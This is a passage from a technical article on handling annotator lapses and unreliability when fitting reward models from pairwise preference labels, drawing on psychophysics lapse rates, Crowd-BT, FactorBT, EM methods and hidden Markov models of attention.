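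This is a milder version of deleting the labels that contradict the reward model, and it has some of the same risk. If the model is confidently wrong about a pair, a correct label looks like a lapse and does little to change the score. The risk is small at the start of training, when scores are close together and every label has about 90% of its usual weight. It grows if the model becomes confident early from a few unrepresentative labels. Unlike the plain loss, the new loss isn't convex in z, so training could end at different rewards depending on where it starts.

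### The 10% in Christiano and colleagues' reward model

Christiano and colleagues used this formula with λ fixed at 0.1, because people still make errors when the reward gap is extreme. They don't explain why they chose that value.

According to the paper, the lapse rate is one of several changes to the basic method that helped in early experiments and are analyzed in a later section. But that analysis never tests the method without the lapse rate. The researchers tried six other changes: choosing comparisons at random, training one reward model instead of several, collecting all the labels at the start, dropping one form of regularization, comparing single frames instead of clips, and fitting the true reward totals directly.

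Removing the lapse rate in those experiments would have shown little anyway, because their synthetic labels contained no lapses. A program generated the labels, 700 per robotics task and 5,500 per Atari game, by always choosing the clip with the higher true reward. The comparison could only have shown how much allowing for lapses worsens the results when none occur.

The same paper also compares synthetic labels with human ones. In the Atari games, training with human labels often worked about as well as training with 40% fewer synthetic labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest that human error, inconsistency between contractors, and the contractors' uneven work rate may explain this. No human-labeled run left out the lapse rate, so the comparison doesn't show how much it helped. The paper gives a good argument for including a lapse rate but no evidence that 10% is the right value.

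### When the labels reveal the lapse rate

A developer might prefer to estimate λ together with the reward. This can't be done from a single pair of outputs, however many people compare them. If 70.8% prefer output A, the reward gap could be 1 with a lapse rate of 10%, or 0.89 with no lapses.

Several pairs can provide it if their gaps don't add up. In the example with X, Y and Z, the comparisons between neighbors imply that 96.6% of annotators should prefer Z to X if nobody lapses, but only 93.4% do. About 300 labels for each of the three pairs would make this difference twice its standard error. If the neighbors were only 0.5 apart instead of 2, the corresponding shares would be 71.0% and 70.8%, and the same test would need more than 400,000 labels per pair. Close comparisons provide almost no information about lapses, for the same reason that 3,000 fairly hard trials provided almost none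 in the Palamedes example.

Large gaps aren't sufficient either, because a flexible reward model can fit the lapses by shrinking the gaps. Suppose a dataset contains only good answers, all equally good, and nonsense answers, all equally bad, with a true reward gap of 4 between the two kinds. Plain Bradley–Terry can fit the labels perfectly with a gap of 2.65. The data can rule out this fit only if annotators also compare both kinds with answers of middling quality.

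A large reward model can also memorize its training labels. If it learns to score every chosen output far above the rejected one, including outputs that annotators chose in a lapse, no training label looks like a lapse and the estimate of λ falls toward zero. Estimating λ on held-out comparisons avoids this, but the model's overconfident mistakes on those comparisons look like lapses and raise the estimate.

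Differences in taste also raise the estimate of λ. In the door example, suppose 75% of annotators strongly prefer the long explanation and 25% strongly prefer the short one. A very large reward gap with a lapse rate of 50% fits these votes perfectly, even though everyone read both answers. A high estimate of λ is therefore a reason to look for disagreement, and it doesn't prove that annotators are careless.

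Estimating λ from gold questions is more reliable, and Palamedes Toolbox likewise recommends adding very easy trials. If annotators get 50 out of 1,000 gold questions wrong, the estimated lapse rate is 2 × 5% = 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 13%. The 1,000 answers can come from 50 people answering 20 questions each, since the aim is one rate for the whole dataset. The gold questions need a very large gap, because attentive annotators still err 1.8% of the time at a gap of 4, which would add more than 3 percentage points to the estimated lapse rate.

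A single lapse rate for all annotators gives the right reward gaps on average, provided they all see the same mix of comparisons, because the formula for preference labels is linear in λ. If half the annotators never lapse and the other half lapse 20% of the time, their choices split the same way as those of a group who all lapse 10% of the time. Palamedes Toolbox's *Simple single-condition Bayesian fit of psychometric function* describes a similar default, in which all the conditions of an experiment share one lapse rate, because lapses by definition don't depend on the stimulus.

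However, the common rate gives individual labels the wrong weight. When a label contradicts a gap of 4, the common rate implies a 76% chance of a lapse. The true chance is zero if the label came from the half of annotators who never lapse and 87% if it came from the other half. Accounting for this difference requires a separate rate for each annotator.

### Fixing, bounding or using a prior

The simplest option is to fix λ in advance. In *Fitting the psychometric function*, Treutwein and Strasburger (1999) say that psychophysicists usually set the lapse rate to zero or a small constant, often without checking it, and warn that a wrong value can bias the other estimates. In Wichmann and Hill's simulations, a fixed value worked well only if it was within about 2 percentage points of the true lapse rate. One of the two researchers regularly found lapse rates from 0 to 10% in data from a single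 observer.

A small fixed lapse rate gives a reward model some protection. With λ = 0.02, a label that contradicts a reward gap of 8 keeps only 3% of its influence. But a rate this small barely corrects the shrinkage in fitted reward gaps that real lapses cause. If the true rate is 10%, assuming 2% raises the fitted value of a gap of 4 only from 2.65 to 2.80.

A second option is to estimate λ within limits. Wichmann and Hill's upper limit of 0.06 for m corresponds to a lapse rate of 12%. They considered anything higher a sign that the observer needed encouragement or replacement. Other researchers set the limit to suit their participants. *A model of audio–visual motion integration during active self-movement* uses 0.02, while *Enhancing simulations with intra-subject variability for improved psychophysical assessments* uses 0.1, or a lapse rate of 20%, to allow for inattention in elderly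 people and neurological patients. For annotators, 12% could easily be too low, since the mistakes that Yeh and colleagues found in Anthropic-HH imply an upper limit of roughly 20% on the lapse rate.

Limits on λ rule out absurd estimates but don't help choose between the values inside the range. If the labels contain little information about λ, the best fit can easily land on one of the limits, as it did when May and Solomon's estimates came out at zero. Such an estimate reflects the limit the developer chose and shouldn't be treated as a measurement.

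A prior is more flexible than a hard limit. It assigns a plausibility to every possible lapse rate before fitting, and the fit combines this with the evidence in the labels. Kuss and colleagues calculate a range of plausible curves instead of one best curve, so the uncertainty about lapses carries over to the threshold and slope. This takes a lot of computation for a large reward model, but a developer can get part of the benefit by adding −log(prior probability of λ) to the total loss.

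The prior has to be informative. In the Palamedes example, the prior for m was broad, with a mean of 0.09, and 3,000 trials narrowed it only slightly. Palamedes Toolbox advises different priors for trained observers, young children and students who take part for course credit. For preference labels, the results of gold questions are a natural basis for the prior. Fifty errors in 1,000 would give a prior centered on a lapse rate of 10%, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points.

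A psychophysicist with 300 trials can expect such a prior to keep the estimate of λ reasonable. But 100,000 preference labels will outweigh 1,000 gold questions, even if a high λ fits the labels better only because annotators' tastes differ. If the gold questions are good, it is safer to estimate λ from them alone, fix it, and fit only the reward to the other labels.

### What goes wrong when λ is too high

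Assuming too many lapses is more dangerous than assuming too few. The table shows the gaps a developer would fit with different values of λ when the true lapse rate is 10%.

| Assumed λ | True gap of 1 | True gap of 2 | True gap of 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.89 | 1.68 | 2.65 |
| 0.07 | 0.96 | 1.89 | 3.36 |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.13 | 1.04 | 2.13 | 6.60 |
| 0.20 | 1.15 | 2.56 | No limit |

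With λ = 0.2, the formula can't predict more than 90% agreement on any pair. But annotators agree 93.4% of the time when the true gap is 4, so the loss keeps falling as the fitted gap grows, and the gap stops growing only because of regularization or the end of training. Lapse rates of 0.07 and 0.13 are both consistent with 50 errors on 1,000 gold questions, but they give fitted gaps of 3.4 and 6.6 for this pair. Small gaps hardly change, so the lapse rate mainly affects the fitted gap between good and terrible answers, which gold questions determine only roughly.

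Setting the lapse rate too high also makes the model treat close calls as errors. Suppose annotators never lapse, and 12% of them choose the worse output when the reward gap is 2. With λ = 0.2, each of those labels has a 51% chance of being a lapse under the formula at that gap, and the fitted gap rises to 3.7 because the model discounts honest judgments that showed how small the difference was. The same effect reduces the influence of people with minority tastes.

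Psychophysicists sometimes deliberately set the lapse rate too high, but this advice doesn't apply to reward models. *Efficient estimation of stereo thresholds* assumes more lapses than its observers had because this reduces bias and error in its adaptive procedure. That procedure fixes the slope in advance and estimates only a threshold, whereas a reward model has no fixed slope to limit the gaps between rewards.

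Since no dataset gives λ exactly, a developer can fit the reward at the lowest and highest plausible values and see which conclusions change. *Path integration from optic flow and the role of eye movements*, a study of how people judge distance traveled, did a similar check by refitting its data with a lapse rate for each participant. The sensitivity estimates changed slightly, but the differences between conditions stayed the same. Prins also finds that comparisons between conditions are robust to errors in the assumed lapse rate. For a reward model, the order of the outputs may be similarly stable, but the size of the largest gaps will change with the assumed λ.

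## Estimating reliability separately for each annotator

A shared lapse rate gives the right gaps on average, but it wastes information if a few annotators account for most of the lapses. Suppose one annotator in ten always clicks at random and the other nine never do. A developer who fits the reward with λ = 0.1 for everyone needs 3.9 times as many labels to estimate a gap of 4 as precisely as one who knows whom to ignore. For a gap of 1, the ratio is only 1.2.

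### Reliability without known answers

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when nobody knows the right answers. They were interested in medical records, where observers can make mistakes about a patient. Their EM algorithm alternates between inferring the true answers, giving more weight to accurate observers, and re-estimating each observer's error rates from those answers.

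This works because reliable people agree with each other more often than unreliable ones do. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla judge the same set of obvious comparisons, on which anyone paying attention would choose the same response. Two people always agree if both are attentive, and agree half the time otherwise. If their attentiveness values are a and b, then

agreement = 1/2 + ab/2

Ana and Ben agree on 86% of the comparisons, Ana and Carla on 72.5%, and Ben and Carla on 70%. The products of their attentiveness values are therefore 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40. Ana's attentiveness is √(0.72 × 0.45/0.40) = 0.9, which makes Ben's 0.8 and Carla's 0.5. But if Ben and Carla always picked the longer response, they would agree every time, and Ana would appear to be the least attentive.

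Dawid and Skene assume that every question has one true answer. In preference data, even attentive people disagree when two responses have similar rewards, so a model of annotators has to include the difference in reward.

### Lapses or low sensitivity

Crowd-BT, a method that Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, introduced, gives each annotator i a separate flip rate εᵢ:

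P(A over B) = (1 − εᵢ)σ(Δ) + εᵢσ(−Δ)

If εᵢ = λᵢ/2, this is the lapse formula for rewards with a separate λ for each annotator. The attentiveness model in *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) has the same curve, written as 1/2 + (1 − λᵢ)(p − 1/2), where p is the chance that an attentive person chooses A. Crowd-BT also allows flip rates above 1/2, for people who usually pick the worse option, and counts their labels in reverse.

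The heterogeneous Bradley–Terry model in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (2019) gives each annotator a sensitivity instead:

P(A over B) = σ(βᵢΔ)

It assumes that some annotators perceive the options with more noise than others. Here too, a negative value describes someone whose choices are reversed.

Suppose an annotator picks the worse response in a third of comparisons with a reward gap of 1. Either a lapse rate of 0.28 or a sensitivity of 0.69 would explain this. But at a gap of 8, the lapse model predicts an error rate of 14%, while the sensitivity model predicts 0.4%.

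The models also weight surprising labels differently. When this annotator's label contradicts a reward gap of 4, its gradient is 0.08 in the lapse model, 0.65 in the sensitivity model and 0.98 in plain Bradley–Terry. Low sensitivity reduces the influence of all the annotator's labels, but the most surprising ones still have the most influence.

Choosing the wrong model can waste good labels. If the annotator lapses 28% of the time, a developer who estimates β alone from comparisons with a gap of 8 will get about 0.23. That estimate implies a 44% error rate at a gap of 1, where the true rate is 33%, so the developer will put too little trust in the annotator's judgments of close calls. A formula with both parameters, λᵢ/2 + (1 − λᵢ)σ(βᵢΔ), avoids this, but it needs more labels from each person, including some at large gaps.

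Chen and colleagues fit Crowd-BT by alternating between the rewards and the flip rates, holding one fixed while they improve the other. This can end at a poor solution, so the starting point matters. If most annotators are good, they recommend starting with a flip rate of zero for everyone. If many are not, they estimate the starting values from a handful of gold questions. They suggest making gold questions from existing pairs that more than 10 people have judged with at least 90% agreement.

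### When careless clicks follow a cue

Crowd-BT treats lapses as coin tosses. FactorBT, which Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, developed, lets them follow cues that have nothing to do with quality, such as screen position or background design:

P(left) = (1 − λᵢ)σ(Δ) + λᵢσ(wᵢ·x)

x describes the cues in this comparison, and wᵢ measures how strongly annotator i follows each cue. An annotator who always clicks left during a lapse has a large positive weight for the left side.

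The benefit is greatest for people who follow a cue only some of the time. Suppose an annotator lapses on 40% of comparisons, always clicks left when they lapse, and gives a label that contradicts a reward gap of 1. Under Crowd-BT, the chance that they were attentive is 45%, whichever side they clicked. Under FactorBT, it is 100% if they clicked right and 29% if they clicked left. Bugakova and colleagues similarly note that an earlier method discards everyone with a position bias, even though some of those people are biased only when they are tired or confused and otherwise give good labels.

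A developer could add response length as a cue, but the fit would be less certain because length, unlike screen position, can be part of the reward. Some attentive people like long answers. The model can distinguish that preference from inattentive choices of the longer response only through comparisons in which the longer response is so much worse that any attentive annotator would reject it.

### An EM algorithm for sensitivity

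Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, estimate rewards and sensitivities together with an EM algorithm. The hidden quantity isn't whether the annotator was attentive. It is an auxiliary random number attached to each label, with what statisticians call a Pólya–Gamma distribution. If these numbers were known, the awkward logistic likelihood would become a quadratic function, which is easy to maximize. The algorithm uses their expected values:

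1. Start with a reward of 0 for every item and a sensitivity of 0.8 for every annotator.
2. For each label, let d be the reward of the chosen item minus that of the rejected one, and let x = βᵢd. Calculate the expected value κ = tanh(x/2)/(2x), which is 1/4 when x = 0 and shrinks as x moves away from zero.
3. Holding κ fixed, alternate between finding the best sensitivities for the current rewards and the best rewards for the current sensitivities. Both have exact solutions.
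4. Rescale the results and return to step 2, until the fit stops improving.

The best sensitivity for an annotator is βᵢ = Σd/(2Σκd²), summed over that person's labels. Suppose an annotator whose current estimate is 0.8 has judged two pairs with a gap of 1 and two with a gap of 2, and got only one of the larger gaps wrong. The values of d are 1, 1, 2 and −2, and the estimate falls to 0.47. Shejole and colleagues add a prior centered on zero, which lowers it further to 0.32. With this prior, the estimate would be 0.96 if all four judgments were correct, but 0.40 after only one correct judgment at a gap of 1, because the prior pulls the estimate for an unfamiliar annotator toward that of someone who clicks at random. A prior centered on the typical annotator would make more sense if most people are attentive.

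The rescaling in step 4 is necessary because doubling every reward and halving every sensitivity leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Shejole and colleagues shift the rewards to average zero, scale them to a root-mean-square size of 1, and adjust the sensitivities to match. A developer could instead set the average sensitivity to 1. The choice of scale doesn't affect a ranking, but it affects policy training, where doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving the penalty strength τ. Crowd-BT doesn't need this step because its scale is already fixed by setting β = 1 for all attentive people.

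Shejole and colleagues prove that no round of the algorithm worsens the fit. They also prove that the solution to step 3 is close to the best one, but only for rewards between −0.1 and 0.1. That range is so narrow that even an ideal annotator would pick the better item at most 55% of the time, and the algorithm produces rewards outside it.

They tested the algorithm on two datasets with known answers. In one, 4,091 people made 250,249 comparisons of 9,150 photographs, judging which person was older. In the other, 624 people made 11,763 comparisons of 472 passages, judging which was harder to read. The table shows how many pairs each method put in the right order.

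| Method | Faces | Passages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 79.01% | 68.04% |
| Crowd-BT | 79.17% | 70.02% |
| FactorBT | 79.16% | 69.47% |
| Heterogeneous Bradley–Terry | 79.20% | 69.53% |
| EM algorithm of Shejole and colleagues | 79.21% | 69.59% |

Estimating each annotator's reliability separately barely helped with the faces, probably because the organizers had already used gold questions to remove poor annotators. For the passages, it helped by 1.4 to 2 points. In both datasets, modeling reliability as lapses or as sensitivity made much less difference than having some reliability parameter for each person. The new algorithm's clearest advantage is speed. It took 7 seconds on the faces, compared with 83 for the heterogeneous Bradley–Terry model and 138 for Crowd-BT.

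The methods differed more when Shejole and colleagues added artificial annotators to the face data, until 44% of all annotators were artificial. Some clicked at random, some always chose the same side and some deliberately gave the wrong answer. Plain Bradley–Terry became much less accurate. The methods based on sensitivity held up best, followed by Crowd-BT and FactorBT. But someone who always clicks at random has β = 0 in the sensitivity model and λ = 1 in the lapse model, and both models give that person's answers no weight. The test therefore doesn't show which model is better for people who lapse occasionally.

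### From a list of items to a reward model

These methods estimate a separate reward for each photograph or passage, which requires many comparisons per item. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast a public ranking of 130 chatbots, based on 1.7 million comparisons, with the data for reward models, in which each response usually appears in only one comparison. No other annotator's label can then directly confirm or contradict the choice. The reward model has to use similar responses to infer which of the two was probably better, and an annotator's estimated reliability depends on how often they agree with the model.

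A reward model that had memorized its training labels would make every annotator look perfectly reliable, so a developer can split the annotators into groups and judge each group with a reward model trained on the other groups' labels.

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, combine a neural reward model with a sensitivity for each annotator, which they call trust. An annotator's labels count as given if trust is positive, count for little if it is near zero, and count in reverse if it is negative. The annotators judge different pairs, so only the shared reward model connects them.

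Because trust can be negative, flipping the sign of every reward and every trust value gives the same predictions. A policy trained on the flipped rewards would learn to do the opposite of what people want. To avoid this, Hosseini and colleagues start all rewards at zero and all trust values at the same positive number, so that the majority of annotators determines the direction of the first update. In simulations with three reliable annotators and one who gave reversed answers, this method found the right direction in all 200 runs, compared with 36% of runs that started from large random rewards. With one reliable annotator and three reversed ones, it found the wrong direction in every run.

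Most annotators might share a shortcut, such as picking the longer response, even if they are unlikely to choose the worse response deliberately. The method would then assign those annotators high reliability and give less weight to the ones who read the responses.

### Judging users by which model they prefer

Cai and Li apply the attentiveness model to people who use a chatbot and occasionally see two answers to their question. Nobody pays these users to choose carefully. The company can't give them gold questions, because they write their own prompts, and it rarely gets two people's judgments of the same pair.

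Cai and Li's solution is to have two unequal language models write the answers. Let μ be the share of comparisons in which an attentive user would prefer the stronger model's answer. Then

P(user prefers the stronger model) = 1/2 + (1 − λᵢ)(μ − 1/2)

If μ = 0.9, an attentive user chooses the stronger model 90% of the time, while a user with an attentiveness of 0.2 chooses it 58% of the time. The calculation uses only the number of times each user chose each model, not the text of the prompts and answers.

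The EM algorithm starts with a guess about how attentiveness varies among users. The simplest version assumes two groups, for instance 80% of users with an attentiveness of 0.98 and 20% with 0.2. The algorithm calculates each user's chance of belonging to each group, then uses these chances to re-estimate the groups' sizes and attentiveness. Suppose users compare Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, with a much smaller version that it beats 98% of the time. A user who chose the larger model in only 40 of 50 comparisons is more than 99% likely to belong to the less attentive group. Another version assumes that attentiveness varies continuously.

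A company can't estimate both μ and its users' attentiveness from clicks alone. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with μ = 0.6, or have an attentiveness of 0.2 with μ = 1. Cai and Li therefore assume that μ is the same for everyone and that the company knows it, for example from a few tens of comparisons labeled by experts. If the company's value for μ is wrong, it will overestimate everyone's attentiveness or underestimate everyone's, but the ranking of users will hardly change, so it can still drop the least attentive fifth.

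Differences between users are more serious. If μ is 0.74 on average but only 0.6 for a specialist whose questions are difficult for both models, that specialist will seem to have an attentiveness of 0.42 even when fully attentive. Cai and Li suggest grouping users by topic or using a reward model to estimate μ for each user.

To test the method, Cai and Li simulated 400 users, each with up to 50 comparisons. When attentive, a user chose the answer that a reward model scored higher, and otherwise chose at random. Cai and Li ranked the users by estimated attentiveness, dropped the bottom 20%, and trained Qwen2.5-7B with DPO on the remaining labels. On prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, the trained model beat the original in 67% of comparisons, compared with 63% when trained on everyone's labels. In seven other combinations of model, prompts and types of users, filtering raised the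 win rate by 1 to 8 percentage points.

The simulation favors the method in several ways. The attentive users all had the same tastes and were never unsure, even when the choice was close. In the UltraFeedback example, exactly 20% of users were careless, so the filter removed the right number of people. The same reward model supplied the users' preferences and determined the final win rates. The benefit might be smaller with real users.

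The method also depends on the difference between the two language models:

| Pair that wrote the answers | μ | Win rate, all users | Win rate, filtered | Win rate, filtered by true attentiveness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B twice | 0.50 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

The filter could not identify careless users when the same model wrote both answers. A very unequal pair makes them easy to find, but Cai and Li warn that its obviously bad answers are less useful for training, and they recommend a moderate difference. Their win rates don't show which is better, since both unequal pairs reached 64%.

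Some users might also prefer the weaker model for good reasons, such as its shorter answers. And if the stronger model writes longer answers, someone who always picks the longer one will look attentive.

### How many labels each annotator needs

Suppose a user's attentiveness is 0.6 and the company estimates it from how often the user chooses the stronger model. The table shows the standard error of that estimate.

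| Labels from the user | μ = 0.98 | μ = 0.74 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| 200 | 0.06 | 0.14 |

With 10 labels and a moderately unequal pair, the estimate is almost useless. With 50 labels, it can distinguish very careless users from attentive ones, but not 0.6 from 0.8.

Estimating how attentiveness varies across the whole population takes far less data. In Cai and Li's simulations with μ = 0.8 and two groups of users, 400 people with 100 labels each were enough to estimate the groups' sizes and attentiveness to within 1.3%. The population estimate helps when a user has given only a few labels. Suppose 80% of users have an attentiveness of 0.98 and the rest 0.2, μ is 0.74, and a new user picks the weaker model three times in a row. Estimated from these labels alone, the user's attentiveness would be zero. Combining the labels with the population estimate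 gives a 45% chance that the user belongs to the attentive group.

Without such pooling, estimating a separate reliability for each annotator can make the learned reward worse. Shejole and colleagues simulated 500 annotators, none of whom gave reversed answers. With only a few thousand labels in total, plain Bradley–Terry ranked the items better than the methods that estimated each annotator's reliability.

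### Dropping annotators or weighting their labels

A developer can use the estimates to drop unreliable annotators, as Cai and Li do, or keep all the labels and put each annotator's λᵢ into the likelihood. The table shows how much information a label gives about the reward gap when the developer knows λᵢ, compared with a label from someone who never lapses.

| Reward gap | λᵢ = 0.4 | λᵢ = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
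| 1 | 31% | 3% |
| 2 | 19% | 2% |
| 4 | 4% | 0.3% |

Dropping an annotator who lapses on 80% of comparisons loses almost no information, but when an annotator lapses on 40%, each of their labels on a close comparison still provides a third as much information as a good label, so dropping many such annotators is a real loss. Cai and Li found that the best cutoff depends on the population. When average attentiveness was 0.75, keeping 80% of users worked best, but when it was 0.5, a stricter filter worked better despite leaving less data.

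Filtering is simpler than weighting and works with any training method. But the remaining annotators still lapse sometimes, so a plain Bradley–Terry fit to their labels will underestimate large reward gaps. Weighting corrects for this, although it relies more on accurate estimates of each annotator's lapse rate. A practical compromise is to drop people who are clearly guessing and use individual lapse rates, pulled toward the population average, for everyone else.

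### Careless people and people with unusual tastes

All these methods measure an annotator's reliability by agreement with other annotators, or with a reward model that mostly reflects those annotators' choices. They can therefore give low reliability to annotators who are careful but have minority tastes. Bugakova and colleagues note that people who prefer a less popular document are neither spammers nor malicious, but a reliability parameter doesn't distinguish between these groups.

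Suppose 80% of annotators like detailed answers and 20% like short ones, and all of them read carefully. Half the comparisons depend on accuracy, and everyone chooses the more accurate answer 95% of the time. The other half depend on length, and everyone chooses the length they prefer 95% of the time. Someone who likes short answers then agrees with the majority on 95% of the accuracy comparisons and 5% of the length comparisons. That is 50% overall, so their estimated attentiveness is zero even though they read carefully.

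The developer then loses the person's good judgments about accuracy as well as their views on length. The reward also becomes more one-sided. Without the minority's labels, the detailed answer wins 95% of the length comparisons instead of 77%, and the fitted reward gap rises from 1.2 to 2.9. This makes the minority's labels look even more like errors, so a method that alternates between estimating rewards and reliabilities can reinforce its initial error.

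Models that allow reversed annotators can do worse when a minority has different preferences. If all the comparisons depended on length and most annotators preferred long answers, those who preferred short ones would disagree with the majority 95% of the time. Crowd-BT would estimate a flip rate near 1 for them and count their votes for short answers as support for long ones. For preference data, restricting flip rates to at most 1/2 and sensitivities to zero or more is safer, unless there is other evidence that an annotator misread the instructions.

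Comparing the low-scoring annotators with each other can show whether they are careless. In the example, two people who like short answers agree with each other about 90% of the time, while two random clickers agree only half the time. When annotators judge different pairs, the developer can train a separate reward model on the low scorers' labels and test it on held-out labels from the same group. If it predicts them better than chance, the low scorers are responding to something in the answers. They could still be using a shortcut, such as always picking the shorter answer, so the developer also needs gold questions that the shortcut gets wrong.

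## Modeling attention that changes over a session

Under a constant lapse rate, whether shared or separate for each annotator, lapses are independent of one another. An annotator with a lapse rate of 0.2 is no more likely to lapse right after another lapse than after an hour of careful reading, so their runs of lapses last only 1.25 comparisons on average. But an annotator who gets distracted may click through the next ten comparisons without reading any of them. If lapses come in runs like this, the order of the labels helps to identify them.

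### A choice rule for each state

A hidden Markov model (HMM) describes a sequence of hidden states in which the chance of each state depends only on the state before it. Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making*, gave each state its own choice rule in the form of a generalized linear model (GLM). The combination is known as a GLM-HMM. In state k,

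P(right) = σ(wₖ · x)

Here x contains the variables that might influence the choice: the stimulus, a constant, the previous choice and the side of the previous stimulus. The weights wₖ measure how much each one matters in state k. The stimulus has a large weight in an engaged state and a small one in a disengaged state, where a large weight on the constant may push most choices to one side.

A table of transition probabilities gives the chance of moving from each state to every other. If an engaged observer stays engaged from one trial to the next with probability 0.98, each spell of engagement lasts 1/(1 − 0.98) = 50 trials on average. A constant lapse rate is the special case with two states in which the observer ignores the stimulus in one state and is equally likely to lapse on the next trial from either state.

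The EM algorithm fits the weights and transition probabilities together. In each round, a forward pass through the session calculates the chance of each state from the choices so far, and a backward pass adds the evidence from later choices. The algorithm then uses these chances to re-estimate the weights and transition probabilities.

### Evidence that lapses come in runs

Ashwood and colleagues fitted the model to the choices of 37 mice, which turned a wheel to show which side of a screen a striped pattern was on and earned water for correct answers. Three states described the mice well: engaged, biased to the left and biased to the right. The mice typically stayed in the engaged state for 24 trials and in a biased state for 12 or 13. One mouse answered correctly on 80% of trials overall, but on 90% when engaged and about 60% when biased.

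A GLM-HMM and a constant lapse rate can produce the same psychometric curve, so only the order of the trials can distinguish them. On held-out trials, the three-state GLM-HMM did better than the constant lapse rate for all 37 mice, and predicted their choices 2.8 percentage points more accurately on average. It also did better than a model in which the weights drift gradually, which suggests that the mice switched abruptly between states.

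The evidence for people is weaker. Ashwood and colleagues reanalyzed the choices of 27 people who judged which of two clouds of dots moved more coherently. Models with two or three states described 24 of them better than a model with a constant lapse rate. But in the two-state model that suited most of them, people were fairly engaged in both states and leaned toward answering "more" in one and "less" in the other. They switched about six times per session. This shows that people's biases shift between stretches of a session, but it doesn't show that their attention does.

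*HMM for Discovering Decision-Making Dynamics Using Reinforcement Learning Experiments* (2024) models people's choices in a reward-learning task as switching between an engaged state and a state of random choice. People responded faster in the random state. Careless clicking would also produce fast, random answers, although that state was defined as random in advance.

### Predicting when attention will switch

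A basic GLM-HMM can detect a switch but can't explain it, because its transition probabilities never change. Mohammadi, Ashwood and Pillow (2025), in *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making*, let them depend on recent events:

P(next state is j, given current state i) ∝ exp(Bᵢⱼ + vⱼ · u)

Bᵢⱼ sets the usual chance of each switch, u lists recent events, and vⱼ sets how strongly each event affects the chance of switching into state j. In data from 37 mice, recent rewards made a switch to a disengaged state more likely. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest that this happened because the mice had drunk enough. However, their measure of reward mostly reflects the last few trials, whereas thirst fades over a whole session. Letting the transition probabilities vary improved the fit by about 0.015 bits per trial, which makes a set of 400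 choices about 64 times as probable under the model.

For annotators, u could include the time since the last break, the number of comparisons so far and the length of the text. Physical signs can help too. Hulsey, Zumwalt and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements*, used a mouse's pupil size and movement to tell, with 88% accuracy, whether it was performing well or disengaged. Annotation software usually can't measure pupil size, but it can record cursor movements.

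Other extensions also model response times by giving each state its own drift-diffusion model. *Joint modeling for learning decision-making dynamics in behavioral experiments* (2025) sets the drift to zero in the disengaged state, so the evidence has no effect on the choice. *Diurnal rhythms of choice* (Senne, Xia and colleagues, 2026) fitted a four-state version to 562,645 choices by 18 rats that lived in their test chambers around the clock. The accurate states were most common in the dark, when rats are active, and the inaccurate ones around feeding time. Evidence accumulated more slowly in the inaccurate states, but Senne and colleagues found no difference in caution. A developer could look for similar daily patterns in annotators' timestamps.

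### A run of surprising labels

For preference labels, each attention state can have its own lapse rate. Suppose an annotator lapses on 2% of comparisons when engaged and 60% when disengaged. After each comparison, an engaged annotator becomes disengaged with probability 0.02, and a disengaged one recovers with probability 0.1. Spells of disengagement then last 10 comparisons on average and take up a sixth of the session, so the overall lapse rate is 11.7%.

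At a reward gap of 4, the annotator picks the worse output 2.8% of the time when engaged and 30.7% of the time when disengaged. This error is therefore about 11 times as likely in the disengaged state.

After a long series of unsurprising labels, the forward pass gives a 4% chance that the annotator is disengaged. Just before the next label, this chance is 0.04 × 0.9 + 0.96 × 0.02 = 0.055. If the annotator then picks the worse output, it becomes

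0.055 × 0.307 / (0.055 × 0.307 + 0.945 × 0.0276) = 0.39

A second surprising label in a row raises the forward estimate to 0.87, and a third raises it to 0.98. If there are four in a row, the backward pass raises the estimate for the first one from 0.39 to 0.96, because three more followed it. But if 19 unsurprising labels follow the first surprising one, the forward estimate falls back to 0.04, and the backward pass lowers the estimate for the surprising label from 0.39 to 0.16.

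The table shows the results for 100 comparisons, all with a gap of 4, of which four have surprising labels.

| Position of the four surprising labels | Chance that the annotator was disengaged | Chance that the label was a lapse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four in a row | 96–99% | 95–97% |
| Every second comparison | 90–97% | 91–96% |
| Every twentieth comparison | 16% | 46% |

A constant lapse rate of 11.7% would give each surprising label a 79% chance of being a lapse, wherever it fell in the session. That is too low for labels in a run and too high for isolated ones, which are more likely to be honest judgments than lapses. The two-state model also raises the probability that an unsurprising label within a run is a lapse. If every second label in the run is surprising, that probability is about 40%, compared with 6% under the constant rate.

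Close comparisons add little to this evidence. At a gap of 1, a surprising label is only 1.5 times as likely in the disengaged state as in the engaged state, so about six such labels provide as much evidence as one at a gap of 4.

The order of the labels can also help distinguish carelessness from unusual tastes. If the comparisons come in random order, an attentive annotator who occasionally disagrees with the reward model will do so at scattered points in the session. But one who disagrees on a third of the comparisons will look disengaged throughout. And if the reward model is wrong about coding questions and the annotator gets ten of them in a row, ten correct labels will look like a lapse in attention.

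A developer also needs enough labels to estimate how often people switch states. Ashwood and colleagues included only mice with at least 3,000 trials. Few annotators label that many comparisons, so it makes sense to estimate one set of transition probabilities for everyone and use it to infer each person's states.

### Lapses as exploration

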